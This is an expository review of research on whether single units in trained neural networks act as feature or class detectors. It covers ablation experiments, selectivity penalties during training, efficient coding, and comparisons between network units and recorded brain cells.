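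Bau and colleagues found that the four units most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A snow unit should also respond to other wintry scenes, which would lower its class selectivity. They also found that units important to many classes matched visual concepts better than units important to one class or none. These results fit the detection account if the features are parts of scenes rather than the trained classes.

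A unit can match a concept and affect the network's output without detecting anything. Bau and colleagues also studied a network trained without human labels to generate pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area of trees in its pictures by 53.3%, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. These units act before the picture exists, so they help draw trees rather than detect them.

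### How far the findings conflict

The three experiments share a method but compare different things:

| Study | Property of the unit | Measure of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Selectivity for a class | Increase in error over all test images |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selectivity for a class, among others | Accuracy lost by the worst-hit class |
| Bau and colleagues | Match with a visual concept | Accuracy lost in distinguishing one class from the rest |

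How important a unit appears depends on how accuracy is measured. In a hypothetical network with 365 classes, removing one unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of three classes and doesn't affect the others, so overall accuracy falls by 60/365, or about 0.16 points. Removing a second unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class, so overall accuracy falls by 1 point. The second unit is about six times as important as the first when measured by overall accuracy, but the first is 20 times as important when measured by the worst-hit class. The first unit behaves more like a detector and the second more like a recoder, so measuring overall accuracy favours recoders.

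Dilution across classes can't explain all of the results, though. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 20 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. The negative correlation in networks trained on CIFAR-10 must have another cause, such as the differences between layers.

The two groups agree about overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, and in their scene network, removing more selective units did slightly less damage. The groups disagree more about how much weight to give the damage to single classes. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage to its worst-hit class was only about 0.22 in magnitude. A correlation of that size accounts for about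 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

Selectivity was a better guide to which class would lose the most accuracy when a unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to units from three networks and used it to predict that class for units in two others. With class selectivity as the input, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

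### Tests in audio and language models

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, removed units from a general-purpose audio network. The network had learned without labels, by predicting hidden parts of recordings. The researchers then used its activations to classify sounds. For nearly every class in eight collections of sounds, they found units that were active for only a few classes. A network with the same architecture trained on labelled sounds had about half as many such units per class. Training on labels was therefore not necessary for class-selective units to form, and may even have limited their variety.

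Classical music and jazz shared 26 of these units. Setting them to zero improved the classification of country and pop, while removing 26 random units had no effect. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the network had misclassified some recordings because it relied too heavily on the shared units. In another test, they removed 22 units shared by angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell for those two emotions and changed little for the others. Removing shared units affected classification in both tests, but only the second removal lowered accuracy for the classes that activated them.

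A test on a language model separates selectivity from average strength. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes removals from Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers. The researchers scored a unit's impact on a given text by the size of its output. They then chose 28 units in each of three ways and set them to zero (the paper's table gives the number as 25):

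| How the researchers chose the units | Average score on six benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (No removal) | 60.6% | |
| At random | 60.5% | −0.1 points |
| Highest average impact | 60.3% | −0.3 points |
| Largest difference in impact between benchmark examples and random text | 42.8% | −17.8 points |

The 28 selective units made up about 0.006% of the total. Removing 560 high-impact units, 20 from each layer, lowered the average by 23.5 points, not much more than removing the selective units did.

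Here, unlike in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, the selective units mattered far more than the others. But they were selective for only one benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short narrative. Removing them lowered the HellaSwag score from 66.9% to 52.9%, and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 36.3% to 2.0%. The model therefore needs these units for much more than HellaSwag. Any property that distinguishes HellaSwag's examples from random text could have made the units look selective.

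Spoofing may also account for part of the drop, since the researchers tried only zero as a replacement value. Removing the units with the highest average impact had almost no effect, so silencing strong units in general can't explain the drop.

### Duplicate units

Ablation can give a unit a score of zero even when the network uses it. Suppose units A and B both output 1 when a curve is present and 0 otherwise, and a later unit signals a curve whenever A + B exceeds 0.5. When a curve is present:

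| Removed | A + B | Later unit signals a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

Suppose units A and B both detect curves, and either one can activate a later unit. The later unit still fires if one of them is removed, but not if both are. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the later unit uses both. If the later unit's threshold were high enough that it needed both inputs, removing either one would stop the signal. A and B respond identically in the two cases, so the result of an ablation depends on the later layers as much as on the unit removed.

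Mueller argues that any method that removes causes one at a time systematically misses causes that are each sufficient alone. Trained networks contain plenty of this redundancy. In a layer of 500 units, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative before the network lost its ability to classify CIFAR-10 images, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. They also cite Meyes and colleagues, who found that removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each separately. Language models contain larger groups of units that can substitute for one another.

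Testing every combination of units soon becomes impractical, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. Removing units cumulatively, as Morcos and colleagues did, reveals redundancy in a layer but doesn't identify which units duplicate each other.

Some training methods encourage redundancy among units. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a network performs better if several units carry the same information. Morcos and colleagues used dropout to train digit classifiers on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell little until the share of removed units exceeded the dropout share, then fell quickly. Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Removing any single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-hit class, although the network's overall accuracy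 was only 2 points lower. The small effect of removing a unit may therefore come from the training method rather than from what the unit represents.

Other units matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe two units, each either on or off. The input belongs to one class if exactly one unit is on, and to the other class otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither unit alone carries any information about the class, so both have a selectivity of zero. Yet setting either unit to zero reduces the network's accuracy to chance. Ablation therefore shows that both units are important, which their selectivity does not, but neither unit is a detector of the class.

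Measuring only the final output can also hide what later layers use. Mueller gives an example from a small language model that continues numbered lists. Marks and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder to find features that affect the model's prediction, including one that represents the next member of a sequence, but their method did not show how that feature arose. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation and found a chain of earlier features, from ones for particular numbers to ones for increasing sequences. Accuracy at the output is therefore only an indirect test of whether a unit serves as a detector.

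### Networks trained with the unit present

Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, so later layers come to depend on the unit that the researcher removes. A drop in performance after removal might therefore mean that the unit carries needed information, or only that the network was never trained to work without it. Replacing the unit's output with the best constant, as Li and Janson do, reduces the second effect but can't eliminate it, since any constant may still convey something to later layers.

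Researchers can also retrain a network after removing units. Bau and colleagues note that retraining can restore a network's overall accuracy even after it loses many units, although they did not retrain in their own experiments. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights, or connections, rather than whole units. After they removed the largest 10% of weights and retrained, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level. Most of the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed other parts of the top 10%, the networks recovered almost completely.

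Retraining a network after removing a unit can show that the network can do without that unit, but not what the unit did before. If a researcher removes the bed unit from a scene network and retrains it until its accuracy on bedrooms returns, another unit may have learned to respond to beds, or the network may have learned to recognise bedrooms by their curtains. To find out what a trained network uses, it is better to leave the other weights unchanged and carefully choose the value that replaces the unit's output.

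### Lesions in a chip with a known design

Even a clean removal with a large and specific effect can suggest the wrong function. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip down to the state of every transistor. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

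Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest, when removed, stopped only one game, so an experimenter might report a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game. A transistor that seems specific to one game may belong to an operation that the other two don't use.

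The same mistake is possible with image networks. Ablation alone could suggest that the bed unit detects youth hostels, because removing it impaired recognition of that class most. The unit's responses suggest that it detects beds, which also explains why recognition of bedrooms got worse. Agreement between what activates a unit and what its removal damages is therefore much better evidence of what the unit detects than either result alone.

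Jonas and Kording think their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something similar with an image network by showing it pairs of pictures that differ only in whether they contain a bed, then testing whether removing a unit eliminates the difference in the network's response.

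## Experiments that change how a network is trained

Ablation tests a network that already relies on the unit being removed, so it can't show whether the network could have learned just as well without developing such units. To find out, researchers have to change part of the training, such as the goal, the labels or the images, and compare the resulting networks.

### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

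Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the goal. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces a quantity called the loss. Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean class selectivity

The classification loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The mean selectivity is the index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be class-selective. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. With α at −1, lowering the mean index by 0.13 reduces the loss as much as multiplying p by about 1.14 for every image.

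For each value of α, they trained 20 copies of a network from different random starts. They used ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

| Network | Mean index without penalty | Mean index with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | Up 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6% |
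| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest α Leavitt and Morcos tried, and at α = 5 ResNet18 reached only about 25% accuracy. In ResNet20, the reward also left many "dead" units, which output zero for every image. They therefore repeated the experiment with a version of ReLU that passes a weak signal when a unit's summed input is negative. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still fell sharply.

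They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a convolutional network to classify images well. The mean selectivity indices are low enough to rule out units that respond to only one class. For example, a layer of 64 units with a mean index of 0.01 can't contain a unit with an index of 1, because that unit alone would raise the mean to 0.016. ResNet20 can therefore classify CIFAR-10 photographs almost as well without such units.

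But the penalty acts only on selectivity for the trained classes, so it does not penalize an edge detector that is equally active for every class. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network doesn't need class detectors, but almost no evidence about detectors of simpler features.

The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising class selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse. So class selectivity seems more useful close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

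### Ways to hide selectivity

A network could reduce the penalty without losing any information. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 3 for its best class and 1 for the others, which gives an index of 0.5. If the network adds 10 to the unit's activation for every image, the means become 13 and 11 and the index falls to 0.08. The next layer can subtract the 10 through its biases, so the rest of the network can stay the same.

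Leavitt and Morcos also measured the precision of each unit's most activating images. Precision depends only on how the unit ranks the images, so adding a constant to the unit's activations doesn't change it. The penalty also lowered precision, so its effect was not limited to raising the units' baselines.

The penalty could also have moved the selectivity from single units into mixtures of them. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos compared layers using canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that ignores rotations and other reversible linear mixing. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity away from the units, a penalised network and an ordinary one should have been as similar as two penalised networks with different random starts. The penalised and ordinary networks were less similar than that at all but the weakest penalty.

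They also searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest possible selectivity. This maximum generally fell as the penalty grew, so mixtures of units had become less selective too. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was about the same whatever the penalty. Some mixtures of units in these layers could therefore still reveal class information, even though training discouraged single units from carrying it.

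### Selective units early in training

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet to find out why networks develop class-selective units if they don't need them. In all four of the network's blocks of layers, the mean class-selectivity index rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). In the first three blocks it then fell over the next few epochs and settled between about 0.2 and 0.4, while in the last block it stayed near 0.7.

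They applied the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three blocks, varying its strength and when it began:

| Strength of penalty | From the start of training | From epoch 5 onward |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (α = −1) | Little difference | Little difference |
| Strong (α = −20) | Much lower accuracy | Almost no loss |

Delaying the strong penalty by a single epoch was enough to avoid most of the damage.

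These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Leavitt and Morcos generally kept α the same throughout training, and found that weak penalties did little harm while strong ones lowered accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues found the same when the penalty began at the start, but found that a strong penalty is nearly harmless if it begins later. A finished network can therefore do without most class selectivity in its early and middle layers, but strongly suppressing selectivity at the start of training makes learning worse. Even the moderate values of α that Leavitt and Morcos used could slow learning. With some of them, ResNet18 took 51 epochs instead of the usual 35 to come within 5% of its best accuracy.

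Ranadive and colleagues call the selectivity that remains in these layers a vestige of early training. They speculate that it begins as a shortcut in which all the layers learn the same crude class signals, with later layers copying them from earlier ones. This could happen in the first few epochs, when early and late layers have very similar activations, which suggests that the network is close to linear. If they are right, a class-selective unit in the middle of a trained network may be left over from a solution the network no longer uses.

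Their ablations only partly support this. Removing the most selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, most clearly in the first and third blocks. But in the first three blocks, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch.

Another reason for caution is that the penalty can outweigh the task at the start of training. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9, and with α at −20, a mean index of 0.35 adds 7. The network may therefore learn badly because the penalty conflicts with the task, not because it needs selective units. The same penalty is harmless one epoch later, which counts against this explanation, but by then the network has learned something it can preserve. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch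 20, so the early suppression did no permanent damage.

Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs lowered accuracy, even when the reward was small (α = 1). During those epochs, either penalizing or rewarding selectivity made the network predict some classes too often.

### Data that produce dedicated units

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) changed the data instead of the loss. They counted dedicated units, whose activations for one class don't overlap with their activations for any other. This is a much stricter standard than a high class selectivity index.

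Their inputs were lists of 500 values, each either on or off, in ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 positions that were on for all its members. In the standard version, a third of the other 450 positions were on at random. The networks had one hidden layer and learned to classify every training example correctly. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were dedicated, and the number depended on the data and the training:

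| Change | Effect on the number of dedicated units |
|---|---|
| Fewer examples of each class | More |
| Fewer random positions switched on | More |
| Some of a class's shared positions switched off at random | Fewer, and none at about 40% |
| One output unit per class, instead of a code spread over 50 outputs | Far fewer |
| Dropout of 70% or 90% | More |

These networks processed one input at a time, so Bowers's argument about ambiguous blends can't explain their dedicated units. Gale and colleagues suggest that the shared block offers a shortcut, because a unit that detects the block also identifies the class. Such a unit is both a pattern detector and a class detector. But the shortcut has to be reliable for dedicated units to appear. None appeared when 40% of a class's block was off, even though the networks could still learn the classes and the block's positions were still nearly twice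 as likely to be on as the random ones.

To explain the effect of the output code, Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few dedicated units and doesn't add more when the output layer already supplies them. The effect is surprising because an output unit for each class might be expected to encourage similar units in the layer below. Image classifiers normally have one output unit per class, so on this account their last hidden layer should contain few dedicated units or none. That fits the study of AlexNet, which found no hidden unit that cleanly separated one class from the rest.

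One suggestion is that dedicated units protect a network against the noise from dropout. If dropout removes 20% of the units at each step, a code spread over the whole layer always loses about a fifth of its units, while a single dedicated unit remains intact 80% of the time. Having several units dedicated to the same class makes it more likely that at least one remains. However, the average number of dedicated units fell slightly at 20% dropout, from 18 to 16, and was only 21 at 50%. It rose to 35 at 70% dropout and 74 at 90%, but engineers seldom use levels that high.

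Gale and colleagues ask whether a network would also develop dedicated units for arbitrary classes, such as two random mixtures of dog and cat photographs, but they do not answer the question. Training a network on such classes would help separate the influence of the labels from the influence of patterns in the inputs.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks without cluster labels on inputs that formed 25 well-separated clusters in 60 dimensions. The network had to predict a number that depended on a different coordinate in each cluster, so it had to identify the cluster to use the right coordinate. They called a unit specialised if its weights lay almost entirely along the direction of one cluster's centre and that cluster's relevant coordinate. They then checked whether more than half of the unit's total squared activation came from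 that cluster.

They tried four kinds of hidden unit. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU units multiply two weighted sums, one of which acts as a gate:

| Kind of unit | Active units, out of 4,096 | Share that were specialised | Share of specialised units that responded mainly to their own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% |
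| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% |

Almost none of the units would have counted as specialised if their weights had pointed in random directions. But even units with the right weights often responded to other clusters, so weights alone don't determine how selective a unit is. Multiplying the two shares in each row shows that about 10% of active ReLU units passed both tests, compared with between 36% and 42% for the other three kinds.

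Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that networks of this type can learn such tasks from far fewer examples than methods that look for one small set of useful directions shared by all the inputs. This suggests that specialised units can be an advantage when a task consists of separate problems. However, the proof compares these networks with other methods, not with networks that lack specialised units. A test like Leavitt and Morcos's, with a penalty on specialisation, would address the question more directly.

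Evidence from other kinds of network is mixed too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites work by Wang and colleagues in which making units less specific to one feature improved a model's performance, and work by Yan and colleagues in which feature-specific units were associated with greater capacity. According to the review, it is unsettled whether training should encourage or discourage such units.

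Units of the same form can also behave differently when trained on different tasks. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built units that each compute two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and output either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). Small networks of these units learned to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, a task suited to this kind of logic. Their units became sharply logical just as the networks mastered the task. In a language model with 125 million weights, most of the logic faded during training, except in the layer nearest the input, and the units acted more like soft gates.

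Oskin then gave some of the language model's units a short, adjustable memory of earlier words. A few of these units, mostly in late layers, became readable as detectors of grammatical cues. One kind fires on a comparative such as "larger" and helps predict the word "than". The small networks and the language model differed in size, design and task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Still, a unit designed to detect a combination of features may do something else if the training goal doesn't reward detection.

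### Sensitivity to common inputs

Researchers have also looked for efficient codes in networks that were not trained to produce them. In *Optimal Coding in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, an early attempt, Weichwald, Fomina and colleagues (2016) measured the correlations between units in two late layers of a trained VGG network. They compared images in the training set's class proportions with 1,000 random mixtures of the classes. Only 33 of the mixtures in one layer, and 7 in the other, lowered more correlations than they raised. Weichwald and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network codes its training distribution close to optimally. But they changed the inputs to a trained network rather than how it was trained, and they reported no comparison with an untrained network. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, and a less even mixture might raise correlations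 in any network that separates classes.

In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) retrained their networks. They began with the fact that people notice small changes of angle more easily near horizontal and vertical than near the diagonals, and that horizontal and vertical edges are the most common in natural images. Efficient coding explains this match as a good use of limited resources. Laughlin's fly cells showed a similar match, with a response curve that was steepest at the most common contrasts.

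Three networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs had the same pattern, although nothing in their training mentioned efficiency. Benjamin and colleagues measured how much a layer's activations y₁, y₂, … changed when they slightly altered a property θ of the image, such as the angle of a striped patch:

D(θ) = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)²

Untrained networks did not share the trained networks' greater sensitivity to horizontals and verticals. Retraining with every image rotated by 45 degrees made the networks more sensitive to diagonals and less sensitive to horizontals and verticals. Some of the original preference remained, and the researchers traced this partly to the way some networks pool neighbouring positions on a rectangular grid. Tests with colour avoid this problem. ResNet18 was most sensitive to the hues most common in ImageNet, and when the researchers shifted all the hues in the training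 images, its sensitivity shifted to match.

D(θ) sums the squared changes of all the units in a layer, so it doesn't show how the change is divided among them. The total is 100 whether one unit changes by 10 or a hundred units each change by 1. Rotating the layer's axes doesn't alter the sum either, because it is the squared length of the vector of changes. The experiments therefore show that input statistics influence what a layer encodes with precision, but they can't show whether any unit detects a vertical edge.

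Benjamin and colleagues explain the pattern by the order in which gradient descent learns. The effect is easiest to see in a network with no function *f* that only has to reproduce its input. The two pixels from the section on efficient coding make a simple case. Their sum had a variance of 1.8 and their difference a variance of 0.2. If the weights start at zero, the strength with which the network reproduces a component of variance v after training time t is

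s(t) = 1 − e^(−vt)

The two components therefore develop at very different speeds:

| Training time | Strength of the sum | Strength of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With unlimited training time, the network would reproduce both components perfectly. Any real training run stops earlier, so the network remains more sensitive to the component that varies more. This happens even without noise, a shortage of units or a penalty on activity, so it can occur in an ordinary artificial network, which has few of the limits that efficient coding assumes.

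However, the result resembles only one version of efficient coding. The whitening code for the same two pixels amplifies the difference three times as much as the sum, the opposite of this result. Gradient descent favours common and strongly varying inputs, but it doesn't automatically remove redundancy.

Common features may also be more useful for the task, so Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness. They trained a small ReLU network to sort striped patterns into 60 ranges of angle, with the most common angles appearing three times as often as the rarest. They then deleted some labels, more often for common angles, until the training set as a whole carried the same amount of information about every angle. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. But when a feature carried no information about the labels, the network didn't learn it, however common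 it was.

Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical explanation covers only linear networks. They suggest that other sources of randomness in training, such as dropout or the choice of images at each step, might contribute to the effect in nonlinear networks.

### Learning the main variations in images

Passi and colleagues built a network without a task or labels. Each layer keeps only the combinations of filter outputs that vary most, calculated from 10,000 photographs, and no error signal passes back from later layers. Like the networks of Benjamin and colleagues, this one favours strongly varying features instead of whitening them.

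The researchers compared the network with the brain using functional MRI recordings, which track changes in blood flow, from eight people who had viewed about 73,000 photographs between them. For each small region of a person's visual cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of a layer's channels to the responses to about 9,000 images, then tested its predictions on about 1,000 others. In the high-level areas involved in recognising objects, the network trained without a task predicted responses much better than an untrained network with the same design. Training it further on labelled images improved the predictions from the sixth layer onward. With 1,000 training images, this combination also did better than training on labels alone, but with 10,000 the two did about equally well.

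The regression tests whole layers. It can combine the channels in any proportions, and its penalty on large weights treats all directions alike, so rotating the channels would leave its predictions unchanged. A good fit to the cortex is therefore not evidence that any one channel matches anything in the brain.

Passi and colleagues also tested how useful the layers were for classification. Networks that began with the unlabelled stage learned to classify photographs faster than networks that began with random weights, even counting the images used in that stage. Shuffling the learned weights removed the advantage. When the researchers froze the first five of the 11 layers and trained the rest on labels, accuracy fell only slightly, but it dropped sharply when the five frozen layers had random weights. Layers shaped only by image statistics can therefore do much of a classifier's early processing.

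Passi and colleagues conclude that strong classification and the best predictions of brain responses still require supervision. The head start also shrank as the number of categories grew. They see the two kinds of learning as complementary, with image statistics providing reusable features and labels refining them.

Only the test with human observers examined single channels, and its results depended on training the earlier layers as well as the last. People matched a channel's images correctly 87% of the time for the full network, but 60% of the time when the learning rule was applied to the last layer alone and the earlier ones were left untrained. People also tended to respond faster for the channels that varied most across images.

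People can recognise what these channels respond to, but the channels aren't feature detectors in the full sense. Both high and low activations are meaningful, so each channel represents a contrast between two kinds of image rather than the presence of one pattern. In the version trained without a task, no later layer takes the last layer's channels as input, so nothing uses their activations as evidence.

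## Comparisons with recorded brain cells

Passi and colleagues compared whole layers of their network with brain scans. Other researchers have recorded from single cells in animals and looked for single network units that respond in the same way. Brains and networks differ in their wiring and experience, so if their cells and units respond in the same way, something they share, such as the statistics of natural images or the demands of recognising objects, probably determines what a unit responds to.

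### One unit or a weighted mix

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show the same pictures to both. In one-to-one matching, they look for a unit whose activation rises and falls with a cell's firing from picture to picture. The more common method is regression, which Passi and colleagues used. It predicts the cell's response r from a weighted mix of all the units in a layer:

r ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

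A good prediction shows that the layer carries the information in the cell's response, but not that any unit carries it in the same form. Suppose a cell follows feature A and ignores feature B, and the two features vary independently by the same amount. One network has a unit for each feature. In another, the units are rotated by 45 degrees, so they follow (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2:

| | One unit per feature | Rotated by 45 degrees |
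|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Correlation between the weighted mix and the cell | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between the best single unit and the cell | 1 | 0.71 |

The regression gives both networks a perfect score because the weights undo the rotation. Only one-to-one matching distinguishes the two networks. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) similarly reports that flexible linear mappings are poor at distinguishing the mechanism a brain uses from alternatives.

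One-to-one matching with thousands of units to choose from will produce some matches by luck, so researchers have to test each match on new pictures. Strict pairing also requires equal numbers of units and cells. Khosla and Williams relax this requirement in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) to compare populations of different sizes while still matching individual responses.

### Curved shapes in area V4

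Area V4 is a middle stage of the monkey's visual pathway. Many of its cells respond when an object's boundary has a particular curvature at a particular angle from the object's centre, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, looked for the same tuning in AlexNet, which had been trained to classify photographs and not on the test shapes.

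They used 51 simple shapes that physiologists had already shown to monkeys. Rotating the shapes gave 362 images. They recorded the responses of 22,096 units, counting each convolutional filter once, and compared them with recordings from 109 V4 cells. To describe a unit or cell, they fitted a model with a preferred curvature μ_c and a preferred angle μ_a. For a boundary point with curvature c at angle a, the model's response is proportional to

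exp[−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²] × exp[−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²]

where σ_c and σ_a set how quickly the response falls off away from the preferred values. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred sharp points at the upper left, and its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the fitted model. The best-fitting V4 cell preferred sharp points on the left, with a correlation of 0.76.

From the second layer onward, the model fit the median unit somewhat better than the median cell. But cells, unlike units, vary in their response to the same stimulus. When Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this noise, the model fit the median cell better than the median unit in any layer. The fit also depended on training. In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in V4 and in the trained network.

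V4 cells also keep their preferences when a shape moves within the part of the image they respond to, but the early unit that preferred sharp points did not. When the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, its overall response stayed at 87% of the maximum, yet it preferred an almost unrelated set of shapes. Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers had typical stability scores close to or above those in V4. The network's most V4-like unit, in the seventh layer, nearly equalled the best V4 cells on both tests.

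Pospisil and colleagues then checked what the most V4-like units responded to in 50,000 photographs. In the second layer, these units responded to texture and stray lines as well as to object boundaries. In the third to fifth layers, many responded to parts of boundaries, such as the rounded undersides of dogs' paws, or the upward points of wolves' ears and church steeples. The ten most V4-like units in the output layer included those for red wolves and ping-pong balls. These ten units respond consistently to simple shapes, but on average the best photograph activated them more than eight times as strongly as the best shape. A physiologist who tested the red wolf unit only with white shapes on a black background would call it a curvature detector. Pospisil and colleagues raise the possibility that V4 cells that seem to encode curvature similarly also need a texture or colour that matters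 to the monkey.

They also matched each cell with its best single unit and compared that unit with the curvature model, testing both on shapes they had not used for fitting. The curvature model did better for 56 cells and the unit did better for 53, but the difference was statistically significant for only 21 cells. For most cells, the unit and the model explained much the same part of the response.

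Trained AlexNet has single units tuned to boundary curvature, although nobody designed it to. The untrained network largely lacked this tuning, so the architecture alone can't explain it. But training exposed AlexNet to natural images and labels at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the images. Pospisil and colleagues suggest that the statistics of object boundaries may be similar across many kinds of input and useful for many tasks.

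### Faces and a network trained without labels

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared a network trained without labels to 159 cells from one of the macaque's face patches. Face patches are small areas of the inferotemporal cortex where most cells respond more to faces than to other things. Researchers had recorded from the cells while two monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces.

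The network, a β-VAE, squeezes each picture through a small middle layer and then rebuilds it. Training minimises

rebuilding error + β × penalty

where the penalty encourages the units of the middle layer to vary independently. It acts on the units themselves, so it can favour one set of axes over its rotations. In the network that Higgins and colleagues illustrate, the middle layer had 11 active units. Changing one unit's activation changed one aspect of the rebuilt face, such as its age, its hairstyle or whether it smiled. The labels were less clear than these examples suggest, since on average only 32% of 300 people agreed on the commonest description of a unit, compared with 12% by chance.

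Higgins and colleagues measured one-to-one matching by predicting each cell's response from the middle-layer units, using regression that sets as many weights as possible to zero. The alignment score is high if one unit has most of the weight and low if many units share it. The β-VAE scored higher than the other models tested, including a network trained to recognise faces, networks that rebuilt faces without the same penalty, and a hand-built model of facial shape and texture. Across 400 versions of the β-VAE, those that separated the aspects of a face more cleanly also matched single cells better, with a correlation of 0.96.

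Higgins and colleagues set a ceiling by scoring small subsets of the cells against the full set. The β-VAE reached this ceiling, but the ceiling was below the maximum possible score. They take this as a sign of substantial redundancy, because several cells had similar preferences.

They also replaced the real cells with artificial ones, each a random mixture of all 159. The alignment score fell sharply, which suggests that the match depends on the individual cells, not just on the information they carry together. This control is weaker than a rotation because all the mixing weights were positive. Even if the real cells were uncorrelated, two artificial cells would typically have a correlation of about 0.64, and this similarity could explain part of the drop.

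Single β-VAE units also explain only part of the cells' responses. For only about 10% of the cells did one unit explain more than half as much of the variation as all 50 units of the hand-built model. All the faces were grey, front-facing and fairly expressionless, and the researchers kept only cells that responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Even so, they could use 12 cells, each paired with one unit, to rebuild recognisable versions of faces that the network had not seen in training.

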